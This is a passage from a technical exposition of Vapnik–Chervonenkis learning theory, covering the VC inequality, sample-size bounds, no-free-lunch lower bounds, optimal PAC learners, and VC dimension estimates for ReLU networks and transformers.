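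Vapnik and Chervonenkis used all $(2m)!$ reorderings of the combined sample instead of swaps within pairs. They reached the same exponent by a "simple but long computation", which they left out. *Symmetrization and Ghost Sample Infrastructure*, part of a library of computer-checked proofs, also uses reorderings. This avoids unnecessary independence assumptions, because the argument only needs every order of the $2m$ examples to be equally likely.

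The swap step gives a looser bound than necessary for classifiers that make few mistakes. Pairs with $\Delta_i=0$ add no randomness to the average, so if only $k$ of the $m$ pairs have a non-zero $\Delta_i$, the exponent improves from $m\varepsilon^2/8$ to $m^2\varepsilon^2/(8k)$. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Symmetrization. Pessimistic VC inequality* has this sharper term for one line, then replaces $k$ with $m$. A classifier with a true error of 10% has a non-zero $\Delta_i$ in about 18% of pairs, so its exponent could be more than five times larger.

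### The VC inequality

Symmetrisation doubles the limit from the swap step, which gives the VC inequality:

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{h\in H}|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|>\varepsilon\Big]\le 4\,\Pi(2m)\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

The Sauer–Shelah lemma, proved by counting shattered sets, limits $\Pi(2m)$ to $(2em/d)^d$ for a class of VC dimension $d$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a generalisation bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class has a gap of at most

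$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d}+\ln\frac4\delta\right)}.$$

The table gives this limit for straight lines in the plane ($d=3$) with $\delta=0.05$. It also lists the limit for a single fixed classifier and the limit obtained by using the exact number of labellings instead of the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

| Examples $m$ | One fixed classifier | All lines, exact count | All lines, Sauer–Shelah |
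|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.048 | 0.057 |

At 10,000 examples, the limit for all lines is about twelve times the limit for one fixed classifier. Comparing two samples halves the discrepancy to be detected, and the swapped quantities have twice the range, so the exponent is one sixteenth of Hoeffding's $2m\varepsilon^2$. These changes to the constants make the limit four times larger. The remaining factor of three comes from the number of labellings.

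The constants in a bound can matter more than the number of cases it counts. Rounding each line to 32-bit numbers gave a limit of 0.059, much better than the VC bound's 0.16, although there are far more rounded lines than labellings. The rounding argument avoids the factor of four because it works directly with the true error. For lines stored this way, it gives a tighter limit than the VC bound at every sample size, but the VC bound holds however a computer stores the line.

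Because the bound shrinks to zero as the sample grows whenever $d$ is finite, Vapnik and Chervonenkis could recover an older theorem of Glivenko's. The growth function of thresholds is only $m+1$, so the share of a sample that lies below a cut-off $a$ approaches the share of the population below $a$, for all cut-offs at once.

### How many examples the bound needs

When $d$ is large, the term $\ln(4/\delta)$ hardly matters, and the limit depends only on the ratio $m/d$. It falls below 1 when

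$$\frac md>8\ln\frac{2em}{d},$$

which requires $m$ to exceed about $44d$. With fewer examples the bound is vacuous. It falls below 0.5 at about $228d$, so for two equally common classes even a classifier with no training errors needs that many examples before the bound is informative. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about $8{,}600d$.

A linear classifier with 1,000 weights and no constant term ($d=1000$) needs about 44,000 examples for a bound below 1 and about 228,000 for a bound below 0.5. When $d$ is small, the confidence term raises the number of examples needed per dimension. With $\delta=0.05$, lines in the plane ($d=3$) need 174 examples for a bound below 1, which is $58d$, compared with about $44d$ for the linear classifier.

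### The bound for zero training error

The bound on true error is much tighter for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample. A fixed classifier with true error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in a finite class $H$ with zero training error has true error at most $\ln(|H|/\delta)/m$. For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples this is about 0.001, compared with the earlier 0.023.

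Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), proved the corresponding result for infinite classes:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } h\in H \text{ has } L_S(h)=0 \text{ and } L_D(h)>\varepsilon\big]\le 2\,\Pi(2m)\,2^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

The proof follows the same steps, but the calculation for the swaps is different. Suppose some $h$ has zero training error and a true error above $\varepsilon$. On a ghost sample of size $m\ge2/\varepsilon$, it makes at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes with probability at least one half. In that case, the combined sample contains at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes, all on the ghost side. If the mistakes are in different pairs, each coin leaves its mistake on that side with probability one half, so they all stay there with probability at most $2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. If a pair contains two mistakes, one is always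 on the training side, so the mistakes can't all be on the ghost side.

Suppose a line makes no errors on 10,000 training examples, and we ask whether its true error could be above 1%. At least 50 mistakes would all have to land on the ghost side, and the probability of that is at most $2^{-50}$, or about $9\times10^{-16}$. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings to about $6\times10^{12}$. Multiplying the two and doubling gives 0.011, so there is at most about a 1% chance that any such line exists. The general VC inequality gives no useful bound for a gap of 1% at this sample size, because its exponential factor is $e^{-0.125}\approx0.88$, which is too large to offset the number of labellings.

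The solved form is

$$\varepsilon=\frac2m\left(d\log_2\frac{2em}{d}+\log_2\frac2\delta\right).$$

For lines with $\delta=0.05$ this gives 0.076 at 1,000 examples and 0.0096 at 10,000. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$, whereas the general limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The difference is large when a small error is required:

| Limit falls below | Any training error | Zero training error |
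|---|---|---|
| 1 | $m\approx44d$ | $m\approx12d$ |
| 0.5 | $m\approx228d$ | $m\approx29d$ |
| 0.1 | $m\approx8{,}600d$ | $m\approx200d$ |

The better rate requires zero training error but not the realisable assumption, so the rule that produced the labels need not belong to $H$. The labels can also be noisy, because each swap moves an input and its label together. For a small but non-zero training error, Blumer and colleagues point to a theorem of Vapnik's on relative deviations, which requires fewer examples than the general bound.

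### Constants in textbooks

Sources state the VC bound differently. MLweb has $2\Pi(2m)$ in place of $4\Pi(2m)$ because its version only rules out a true error that is too high, not one that is too low. This hardly affects the result; for lines and 10,000 examples, the limit changes from 0.164 to 0.163.

*From Approximation to Emergence* and van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5*, state the theorem with an unspecified constant $C$. This shows how the required sample size grows with $d$, but without a value for $C$ we can't calculate whether a bound is vacuous.

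A theorem can also be correct but much too weak for calculation. Course slides from ENS Lyon give a version whose limit is proportional to $1/\delta$, and explain that $\log(1/\delta)$ could replace it. Their version is enough to prove that a class of finite VC dimension is learnable, but for lines, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, it gives a limit above 1, while the VC inequality gives 0.16.

Formulas for the required sample size often lose accuracy when authors simplify them. Blumer and colleagues show that

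$$m\ge\max\left(\frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2\delta,\ \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples are enough for a true error of at most $\varepsilon$ when the training error is zero. For lines with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ this gives 1,686 examples, but solving their original inequality directly gives 729.

Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz (2024), in *Rethinking Generalization of Classifiers in Separable Classes Scenarios and Over-Parameterized Regimes*, write the zero-error bound with $e^{-\varepsilon m/2}$ in place of $2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. They calculate that for lines and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on the probability drops below 1 at 410 examples. With base 2, which the swap argument gives, it takes 630.

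The calculations that follow use $4\Pi(2m)e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$ in general and $2\Pi(2m)2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$ for zero training error, with $(2em/d)^d$ as the limit on $\Pi(2m)$.

### Independent draws

The first of the proof's four premises is that the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. Hoeffding's inequality needs independence to limit the error of a fixed classifier, and symmetrisation needs it so that the ghost sample can test $h_S$ fairly. In the swapping step, as MLweb notes, independence lets us multiply the probabilities of the two examples in a pair, and the shared distribution lets us swap them.

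Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 5,000 different ones, each stored twice. The effective sample size is 5,000, so the correct limit for a class with $d=3$ is 0.23, rather than the 0.16 obtained by counting the duplicates. If the new examples come from a different source, so does the ghost sample, and swapping it with the training sample changes the probabilities. The bound then does not apply to error on the new source.

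### A class fixed before the data

The count $\Pi(2m)$ has to include every classifier that the method could have returned on any sample. If someone chooses the class after looking at the data, the count is too small.

In the extreme case, someone could declare after training that $H$ contains only the memorising table. The formula for one classifier would then give a bound of 0.014 on the table's gap at 10,000 examples, although the actual gap is 0.5.

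To choose between several classes, one can list them in advance and split the failure probability $\delta$ equally among them. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if there are $n$ classes and each class's bound is applied with $\delta/n$ in place of $\delta$, all the bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Choosing among ten classes that each have $d=3$ raises the limit at 10,000 examples only from 0.164 to 0.170.

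### Every distribution

The final formula does not depend on the distribution $D$. Chebyshev's inequality uses only $p(1-p) \le 1/4$, Hoeffding's uses only the range of the variables, and the growth function is computed for the worst possible set of points. The bound is therefore the same for easy and hard tasks.

Knowing something about $D$ can give a better bound, because the proof still works with the average number of labellings over samples drawn from $D$ instead of the maximum. For example, the class of all lookup tables has growth function $2^m$ and infinite VC dimension. If only 1,000 different inputs ever occur, however, the class can produce at most $2^{1000}$ labellings of a sample of any size. Putting that number in place of $\Pi(2m)$ limits the gap to 0.24 at 100,000 examples.

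Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that uniform convergence holds for a given distribution if and only if a certain ratio tends to zero as the sample size $m$ grows. The ratio is the average base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings the class can produce on a random sample of size $m$, divided by $m$. For the lookup tables on 1,000 inputs, the ratio is at most $1000/m$, so uniform convergence holds. If the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, no input repeats, so the ratio is always 1 and uniform convergence fails.

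### Every member at once

The VC bound covers every classifier in the class, so the union bound must count every labelling the class can produce, including those the learning method would never choose.

Martinetz and colleagues showed experimentally that the VC bound can require far more examples than training needs. They drew points from a disc in which a straight line separates the two classes, and trained a polynomial classifier of degree 10, which has 65 weights, until it made no training errors. Their version of the zero-error bound requires at least 8,592 examples to ensure that the true error exceeds 10% in no more than a quarter of cases. In 10,000 training runs at each sample size, about 16 examples were enough to meet that target. The bound has to ensure that no bad classifier in the class fits the data, whereas the training algorithm only had to avoid choosing one. The bound also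 has to hold for much harder distributions, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two requirements accounts for more of the difference.

### The bad event needs a probability

The proof also depends on a technical condition that textbooks often leave unstated. The proof calculates the probability that *some* classifier in an infinite class has very different errors on the two samples, but for unusual classes that event may not have a well-defined probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed that it does.

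Blumer and colleagues describe a class for which the assumption fails. Their example assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, which makes it possible to order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many before it. "Countably many" means that they can be listed one after another, and a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being on such a list. Each classifier gives − to all numbers before some cut-off in this order and + to the rest. The classifiers are thresholds in this order, so the VC dimension is 1.

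Suppose that the correct label is always −. For any finite sample, a learning method can place the cut-off just after the last sample point in the order. The resulting classifier makes no training errors, but it gives + to all but countably many numbers, so its true error is 100%. This happens at every sample size, even though the VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one classifier.

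Classes used in practice don't behave like this. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, proves that in the realisable case the argument is valid whenever the classifiers depend on their parameters in a suitably regular way (a "Borel" parameterisation), as lines and ordinary neural networks do. The argument requires only that the bad event differ from a standard measurable set by something of probability zero, a weaker requirement than in earlier work. The paper includes a version checked by the proof assistant Lean.

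## Why no better bound holds for every distribution

The VC inequality gives no bound below 100% until there are about $44d$ examples, and the version for zero training error needs about $12d$. A tighter proof could lower these numbers, but with fewer than about $0.7d$ examples, no informative bound can hold for every classifier in the class and every distribution.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

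Suppose a class shatters some set of $2m$ inputs, which requires $m\le d/2$. Examples are drawn uniformly from this set, and one fair coin toss per input fixes its label. The labels then contain no noise, and however the coins land, some member of the class labels every input correctly.

A learner receives $m$ examples, which include at most $m$ different inputs, so at least half of the $2m$ inputs are missing from the sample. The coins are independent, so the labels in the sample give no information about the labels of the missing inputs. Whatever method the learner uses, it is wrong on each missing input with probability one half, so its expected error is at least $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$.

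This figure is an average over all $2^{2m}$ labellings, so the learner's expected error is at least 1/4 on at least one fixed labelling. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, uses this to bound the probability $p$ that the error exceeds 1/8. The expected error is at most $p+(1-p)/8$, which can reach 1/4 only if $p$ is at least 1/7.

The no-free-lunch theorem holds even if the learner uses random numbers, has unlimited computing time, returns a classifier from outside $H$ and knows in advance which $2m$ inputs can occur. Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked version of the theorem, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it, in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

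Linear classifiers with 1,000 weights and no constant term shatter the 1,000 points that lie one unit along each axis. A sample of 500 examples from these points contains repeats, so it misses about 61% of them, and the expected error is at least 30%. With 1,000 examples it is still at least 18%. In general, $m$ examples from $d$ shattered points leave an average error of at least

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)^m\approx\frac12\,e^{-m/d}.$$

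A table that stores its training examples and guesses elsewhere attains this value exactly. On this problem, no learner does better than memorising.

The bad labelling depends on the learner, because any particular labelling is easy for a learner that ignores its data and always returns that labelling. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that succeeds on every distribution, but it doesn't show that there is a distribution on which all learners fail.

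Sutherland also answers the stronger reading, that all learning methods are equally good. They are equally good on unseen inputs if we average over all possible labellings, but the labels people care about are not random, and experience shows that some classes suit them better than others. We can't tell which from the VC dimension. Multiplying every classifier in $H$ by any fixed function $f$ with values +1 and −1 gives a class that shatters the same sets as $H$. Straight lines multiplied by a random $f$ still have $d=3$ and the same limit on the gap, but they would fit real data badly.

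### The worst member of the class

An expected error of 1/4 is better than guessing, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an informative bound. A uniform convergence bound must also hold for the worst member of the class, which is a stricter requirement.

In the earlier example of $d$ equally likely shattered points, the class contains, for any labelling, a classifier that is right on every point in the sample and wrong on every other point. Its training error is zero, so ERM may return it. Its true error is the share of points missing from the sample, about $e^{-m/d}$. With $d=1000$, that is 61% for 500 examples and 99% for ten. The share stays above 50% until $m$ reaches about $0.69d$, so below that size no bound of this kind can be informative for two equally common classes.

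The zero-error bound becomes informative at about $29d$. Better proofs could in principle help between $0.69d$ and $29d$, but not below.

### The fundamental theorem

If $d$ is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, so some distribution defeats any given learner at every sample size. This is the missing piece of what Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For classifiers with two labels, the following are equivalent:

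1. The VC dimension of $H$ is finite.
2. Uniform convergence holds at a sample size that depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, whatever the distribution.
3. For every distribution, ERM comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best error in $H$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, again at a sample size that depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.
4. Some learner does the same for every *realisable* distribution, meaning one on which some member of $H$ has zero true error.

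The VC inequality leads from the first statement to the second. For the third, let $h^*$ be the best member of $H$ and $\hat h$ the classifier that ERM returns. If every training error is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true error, then

$$L_D(\hat h)\le L_S(\hat h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le L_S(h^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le L_D(h^*)+\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because ERM returns the classifier with the fewest training mistakes. The fourth statement is a special case of the third, and the fourth implies the first by the no-free-lunch theorem. The equivalence requires the technical condition that Blumer and colleagues' strangely ordered thresholds violate.

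Learning in the sense of the third and fourth statements is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$.

### Lower bounds for larger samples

Equally likely points stop being hard once $m$ is several times $d$, since the sample then contains nearly all of them. A different distribution remains hard. Put probability $1/m$ on each of $d-1$ shattered points and the rest on one more. The sample misses each rare point with probability $(1-1/m)^m$, or about $1/e$, and a missed point costs the learner half of $1/m$ on average. Adding these up gives an expected error of about

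$$\frac{d-1}{2em}.$$

Devroye and Lugosi (1995) quote this bound, with a small correction factor, for every $m\ge d-1$. No learner's worst-case error can shrink faster than in proportion to $d/m$.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved the corresponding result with a failure probability $\delta$ in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon\le1/8$ and $\delta\le1/100$, any learner needs at least $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples. For $d=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 3,122 examples. Devroye and Lugosi later raised the coefficient by a factor of 8/3.

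Confidence has its own cost. Suppose two classifiers differ only on a region of probability slightly above $\varepsilon$. If the sample misses the region, which happens with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the learner can't tell which of them is correct. To keep that probability below $\delta$, it needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples. Together, the two requirements mean that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to

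$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

### The logarithm in empirical risk minimisation

In the realisable case, ERM is known to succeed with a number of examples of order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) credits Auer and Ortner with showing in 2007 that the extra factor $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is unavoidable.

The class of lookup tables that give − to at most $d$ listed inputs and + to the rest shows where the logarithmic factor comes from. Let $d=10$, let 2,000 inputs be equally likely, and let every correct label be +. A sample of 10,000 examples misses about 13 of the inputs. ERM may return a table that lists ten of those as −, since that table makes no training mistakes. Its error is then 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, which is five times $d/m$. Seeing the last few inputs takes disproportionately many examples, because each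 new example is unlikely to be one of them.

A careful version of ERM would return the all-plus table here. But Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy note in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) that for some classes no *proper* learner, meaning one that must return a member of $H$, can avoid the logarithm.

### Majority votes

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether any learner could match their lower bound. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) showed that a learner that takes a majority vote matches it up to a constant factor.

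His argument builds on an idea of Hans Simon's. Suppose a first classifier has true error $p$, and we train a second one on $m$ fresh examples until it makes no mistakes on them. About $pm$ of those examples fall where the first classifier is wrong. On that region the second classifier has in effect trained on $pm$ examples, so its error there is at most of order $d\ln(pm/d)/(pm)$. The probability that both are wrong is at most $p$ times this, or $d\ln(pm/d)/m$. If $p$ is about $d\ln(m/d)/m$, the logarithmic factor falls from $\ln(m/d)$ to $\ln\ln(m/d)$, which is a drop from 6.9 to 1.9 at a thousand examples per dimension.

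Simon repeated this step with more classifiers, which left a very slowly growing factor. Hanneke removed that factor by training the voting classifiers on overlapping subsamples, chosen recursively so that each classifier uses more of the data.

Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that a simpler method, a majority vote of three ERM classifiers, has the optimal expected error, and conjectured that it is also optimal with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. The learner splits the sample into three equal parts, trains one classifier with zero training error on each, and lets them vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, so its error is at most the sum, over the three pairs, of the probability that both classifiers are wrong. The main step of the proof shows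 that each of these probabilities is of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/m$.

In the lookup-table example, suppose each of the three classifiers puts its ten minuses on inputs picked at random from those missing from its own third of the data. Each has an error of 0.5%, but two of them rarely pick the same input, so the vote's error is below 0.01%. If they instead take the first ten missing inputs in a fixed order, their mistakes overlap much more. The vote's error is then about 0.2%, and the theorem has to cover this case as well as the first.

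These gains depend on independent data. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) study an adversary who sees the sample and adds correctly labelled inputs. Adding a constant number of points is enough to raise the error of the three known optimal voting methods back to order $d\ln(m/d)/m$. ERM keeps its guarantee however many points the adversary adds, because the correct rule still makes no training mistakes and a bad classifier must still fit the original sample for ERM to choose it.

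### More than two labels, and the constants

For more than two labels, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension takes the place of the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points for which the class produces a finite, non-empty collection of labellings such that, for each labelling and each point, the collection contains another labelling that differs only at that point. With two labels, flipping any single label gives another labelling in the collection, so the collection contains every labelling and the definition reduces to shattering. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proved a conjecture from 2014 and thereby established the optimal rate, which is the two-label rate with the DS dimension in place of $d$.

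His result also has a usable constant. A vote over a different kind of predictor reaches error $\varepsilon$ with $9.64\,(d+\ln(2/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. For large $d$, where the confidence term hardly matters, this is how it compares with the classical zero-error bound and with the lower bound from rare points:

| Target error | Every learner can fail below | Pabbaraju's learner succeeds from | Classical bound covers ERM from |
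|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8d$ | $96d$ | $200d$ |
| 1% | $18d$ | $960d$ | $2{,}800d$ |
| 0.1% | $184d$ | $9{,}600d$ | $35{,}000d$ |

Decades of work on the logarithm have cut the guaranteed sample size by a factor of two to four at these error rates. The first two columns still differ by a factor of about fifty. A bound with an optimal rate can also have a constant too large to be useful. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem for the majority of three is $10^7$, so the theorem gives no error bound below 100% with fewer than ten million examples per dimension.

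### Agnostic learning

The agnostic case assumes nothing about $L^*$, the error of the best member of $H$, and the goal is an error within $\varepsilon$ of $L^*$. ERM achieves an excess error over $L^*$ of order $\sqrt{(d+\ln(1/\delta))/m}$, and no learner can improve on this order in the worst case. Sutherland quotes the result that for any learner there is a distribution on which the excess is at least $\sqrt{d/(320m)}$ with probability at least 1/64.

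The square root comes from noise in the labels. Suppose the label at each of $d$ shattered points is + either 55% or 45% of the time. It takes about 270 examples at a single point to tell which with 95% confidence, and four times as many if the percentages are 52.5% and 47.5%. Since examples at one point give no information about the others, the total number needed is of order $d/\varepsilon^2$.

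The VC inequality has an additional factor of $\ln(2em/d)$ under the root. This logarithm is an artifact of the proof, which uses a union bound that is loose for similar classifiers. Chaining, a refinement that compares classifiers at coarse scales first and then at finer ones, removes the logarithm.

ERM is not quite optimal when $L^*$ is small. The best possible excess then shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{L^*d/m}$, and Hanneke and colleagues proved that every proper learner, including ERM, can exceed this by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/L^*)}$, which is about 2.1 for $L^*=1\%$. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives the first learner that matches the lower bound at every $L^*$, though with a constant of $2\times10^8$.

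Memorising can help when the labels are noiseless but no member of $H$ fits them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) combines ERM with stored training examples. If any two members of $H$ differ on at most $K$ inputs, the number of examples needed grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Two straight lines can differ on infinitely many inputs, so this result gives no improvement for lines.

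### One rate for all distributions, or success on each

All these lower bounds let the bad distribution change with the sample size, but in practice the data source stays the same as the sample grows. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) therefore ask how fast a learner's error falls on each fixed realisable distribution, allowing the rate to depend on the distribution.

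A learner's error can fall quickly on each distribution even when no useful bound holds for all of them at once. Divide the inputs into blocks, with $k$ inputs in block $k$, and let each classifier label one block arbitrarily and every other input −. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. For any learner given 10,000 examples, some labelling of equally likely inputs from block 20,000 gives an expected error of at least 30%. On any one realisable distribution, however, all the + labels lie in a single block of fixed size, so the expected error of a learner that memorises its examples and predicts − elsewhere falls exponentially with the number of examples. On equally likely inputs from block 1,000, its expected error after 10,000 examples is below 0.005%.

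Bousquet and colleagues prove that, for any nontrivial class, the best achievable error on each distribution falls in one of only three ways: exponentially, in proportion to $1/m$, or arbitrarily slowly. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) find a fourth rate for ERM, $\ln(m)/m$, so the logarithm can persist even when the distribution is fixed.

The class of all classifiers belongs to the slowest group. Under mild conditions there are learners, including some based on nearest neighbours, whose error tends to zero on every realisable distribution. But for each such learner and any rate of convergence to zero, however slow, there is a distribution on which the learner's error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

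When the VC dimension $d$ is large and the sample size $m$ is at most $d$, every learner has an expected error of at least about 18% on *some* distribution. The proof builds that distribution by labelling a shattered set with coin flips. Whether a learner fails on photographs or emails depends on how their labels relate to their inputs, which $m$ and $d$ do not measure.

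## What the bound gives for neural networks that fit random labels

The VC inequality limits the generalisation gap to less than 100% only when there are more than about 44 training examples per unit of VC dimension. We can work out the VC dimension $d$ by hand for lines and rectangles, but for neural networks we rely on theorems that limit $d$ in terms of the number of weights and layers. Experiments give separate evidence, because if a network can be trained to fit random labels, its class must be able to produce a great many labellings. Either way, the classical bound for ordinary networks is far above 100%.

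### ReLU networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, which also counts as a weight, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The output unit doesn't apply this function, and the sign of its sum is the label.

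A single unit is a linear classifier, whose VC dimension equals its number of weights. Extra layers can raise the VC dimension well above the number of weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers has a VC dimension of at most order $WL\log W$. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is of order $WL\log(W/L)$.

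The upper limit comes from counting labellings. Fix $m$ inputs and treat the weights as variables. The network's score on each input is then a function of the weights, and a labelling is the list of signs of these $m$ functions. If the functions were polynomials, a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren's work of 1968 would limit the number of lists. It states that $m$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $W\le m$ variables can produce at most

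$$2\left(\frac{2emD}{W}\right)^{W}$$

different lists of signs.

The score of a ReLU network is not a single polynomial, because each unit switches between two formulas depending on the sign of its sum. The proof therefore goes through the network one layer at a time. The sums in the first layer are polynomials of degree 1 in the weights, so Warren's lemma limits the number of on–off patterns that this layer can show on the $m$ inputs. Each pattern corresponds to a region of possible weight settings. Within one region no first-layer unit switches, so the sums in the second layer are polynomials of degree 2, and the lemma applies again. Multiplying the counts for all the layers gives

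$$\Pi(m)\le\prod_{i=1}^{L}2\left(\frac{2em\,i\,k_i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of units in layer $i$ and $W_i$ is the number of weights in layers 1 to $i$.

If the network shatters $m$ points, the left side is $2^m$. Taking logarithms shows that $m$ is at most a logarithmic factor times $W_1+\dots+W_L$, and this sum is at most $LW$. A first-layer weight counts in every term and a last-layer weight in only one, so weights near the input can contribute more to the VC dimension. If the units output only 0 or 1, each layer's outputs are constant within a region, so the next layer's sums depend only on its own weights. Every weight then counts once, and the VC dimension is of order $W\log W$ at any depth.

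The theorem also has a version with explicit constants. A network with 2,352 inputs (enough for a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels), one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and a single output has 1,205,249 weights. The theorem gives an upper bound of about 38 million on its VC dimension.

### Labels stored in weights

The networks that come close to the upper limit store one label in each digit of a weight, as the sine classifier did with its single parameter. In Bartlett and colleagues' construction, each input specifies a pair of whole numbers $(j,i)$. For each $j$, the network has one weight whose binary digits are the labels of the inputs $(j,1)$, $(j,2)$ and so on. The first layer selects the weight for $j$, and the remaining layers extract its digits and output the $i$-th one.

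The network reads a weight's first $r$ binary digits by testing in parallel which of $2^r$ equal parts of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the weight. It then removes those digits, shifts the rest to the front and repeats the step. With 1,000 stored weights, ten digits in each and one digit read per step, the whole network has 1,322 weights and 53 layers. It shatters 10,000 points, because adjusting only the 1,000 stored weights can produce all $2^{10,000}$ labellings.

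The logarithm in the lower bound comes from reading several digits per step. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that this technique cannot give a better lower bound. Extracting the last of $b$ binary digits is the same task as telling whether a whole number below $2^b$ is odd or even, and they showed that a ReLU network needs a certain minimum depth to do this.

These lower bounds are for specially built networks, and *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) points out that they need carefully designed, sparse connections. It proves a lower bound for a wide range of ordinary rectangular networks, though with different units. Most of the units output only 0 or 1, and $s$ units in each layer are linear. With $L$ layers of width $p$, the VC dimension is, up to a logarithmic factor, the larger of $L^2ps$ and $Lp^2$. The number of weights is roughly $Lp^2$, so the VC dimension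 is of that order when there are few linear units, and $L$ times larger when there are about $p$ in each layer.

### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention step, each position scores every position up to its own and takes in information mainly from those with high scores.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses hard attention, in which each position uses only the highest-scoring position, or an average if several tie. For transformers with $W$ weights, $L$ layers and inputs of $T$ tokens, the paper proves that the VC dimension is at most of order $LW\log(TW)$, and that some transformers reach order $LW\log(TW/L)$.

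The upper limit again follows from Warren's lemma. The signs of the differences between scores determine which position has the highest score, and within each region these differences are polynomials in the weights. One attention head needs on the order of $T^3$ such comparisons per input, since each of the $T$ positions requires comparing all pairs of the others. But the number of polynomials enters the exponent only through a logarithm, so the input length contributes only a factor of order $\log T$.

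To prove the lower bound, Yang and colleagues put a lookup table in the input. The input's first $T-1$ positions list all possible labellings of $B$ points, where $B$ is $\log_2(T-1)$ rounded down. A weight stores the address of the labelling that the transformer should output, and one attention step retrieves that labelling. With $T=4{,}096$, each lookup provides 11 labels. One weight can store $L$ addresses, one for each layer, and the transformer has on the order of $W$ such weights.

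For a billion weights, 30 layers and 4,096 tokens, $LW\log_2(TW)$ is about $1.3\times10^{12}$. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the VC dimension, because the theorem leaves out the constants and the matching lower bound applies to a specially built transformer. The proof also assumes exact real-number weights and no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use.

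Softmax, the usual form of attention, weights every position in proportion to the exponential of its score. Yang and colleagues explain that their method doesn't carry over to softmax, because exponentials are not polynomials. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that softmax transformers with real-number weights also have a finite VC dimension. For a fixed architecture it grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length, and for some architectures it grows at least in proportion to the length. For an input length of 4,096, the fourth power is about $2.8\times10^{14}$, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the architecture.

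### Weights with limited precision

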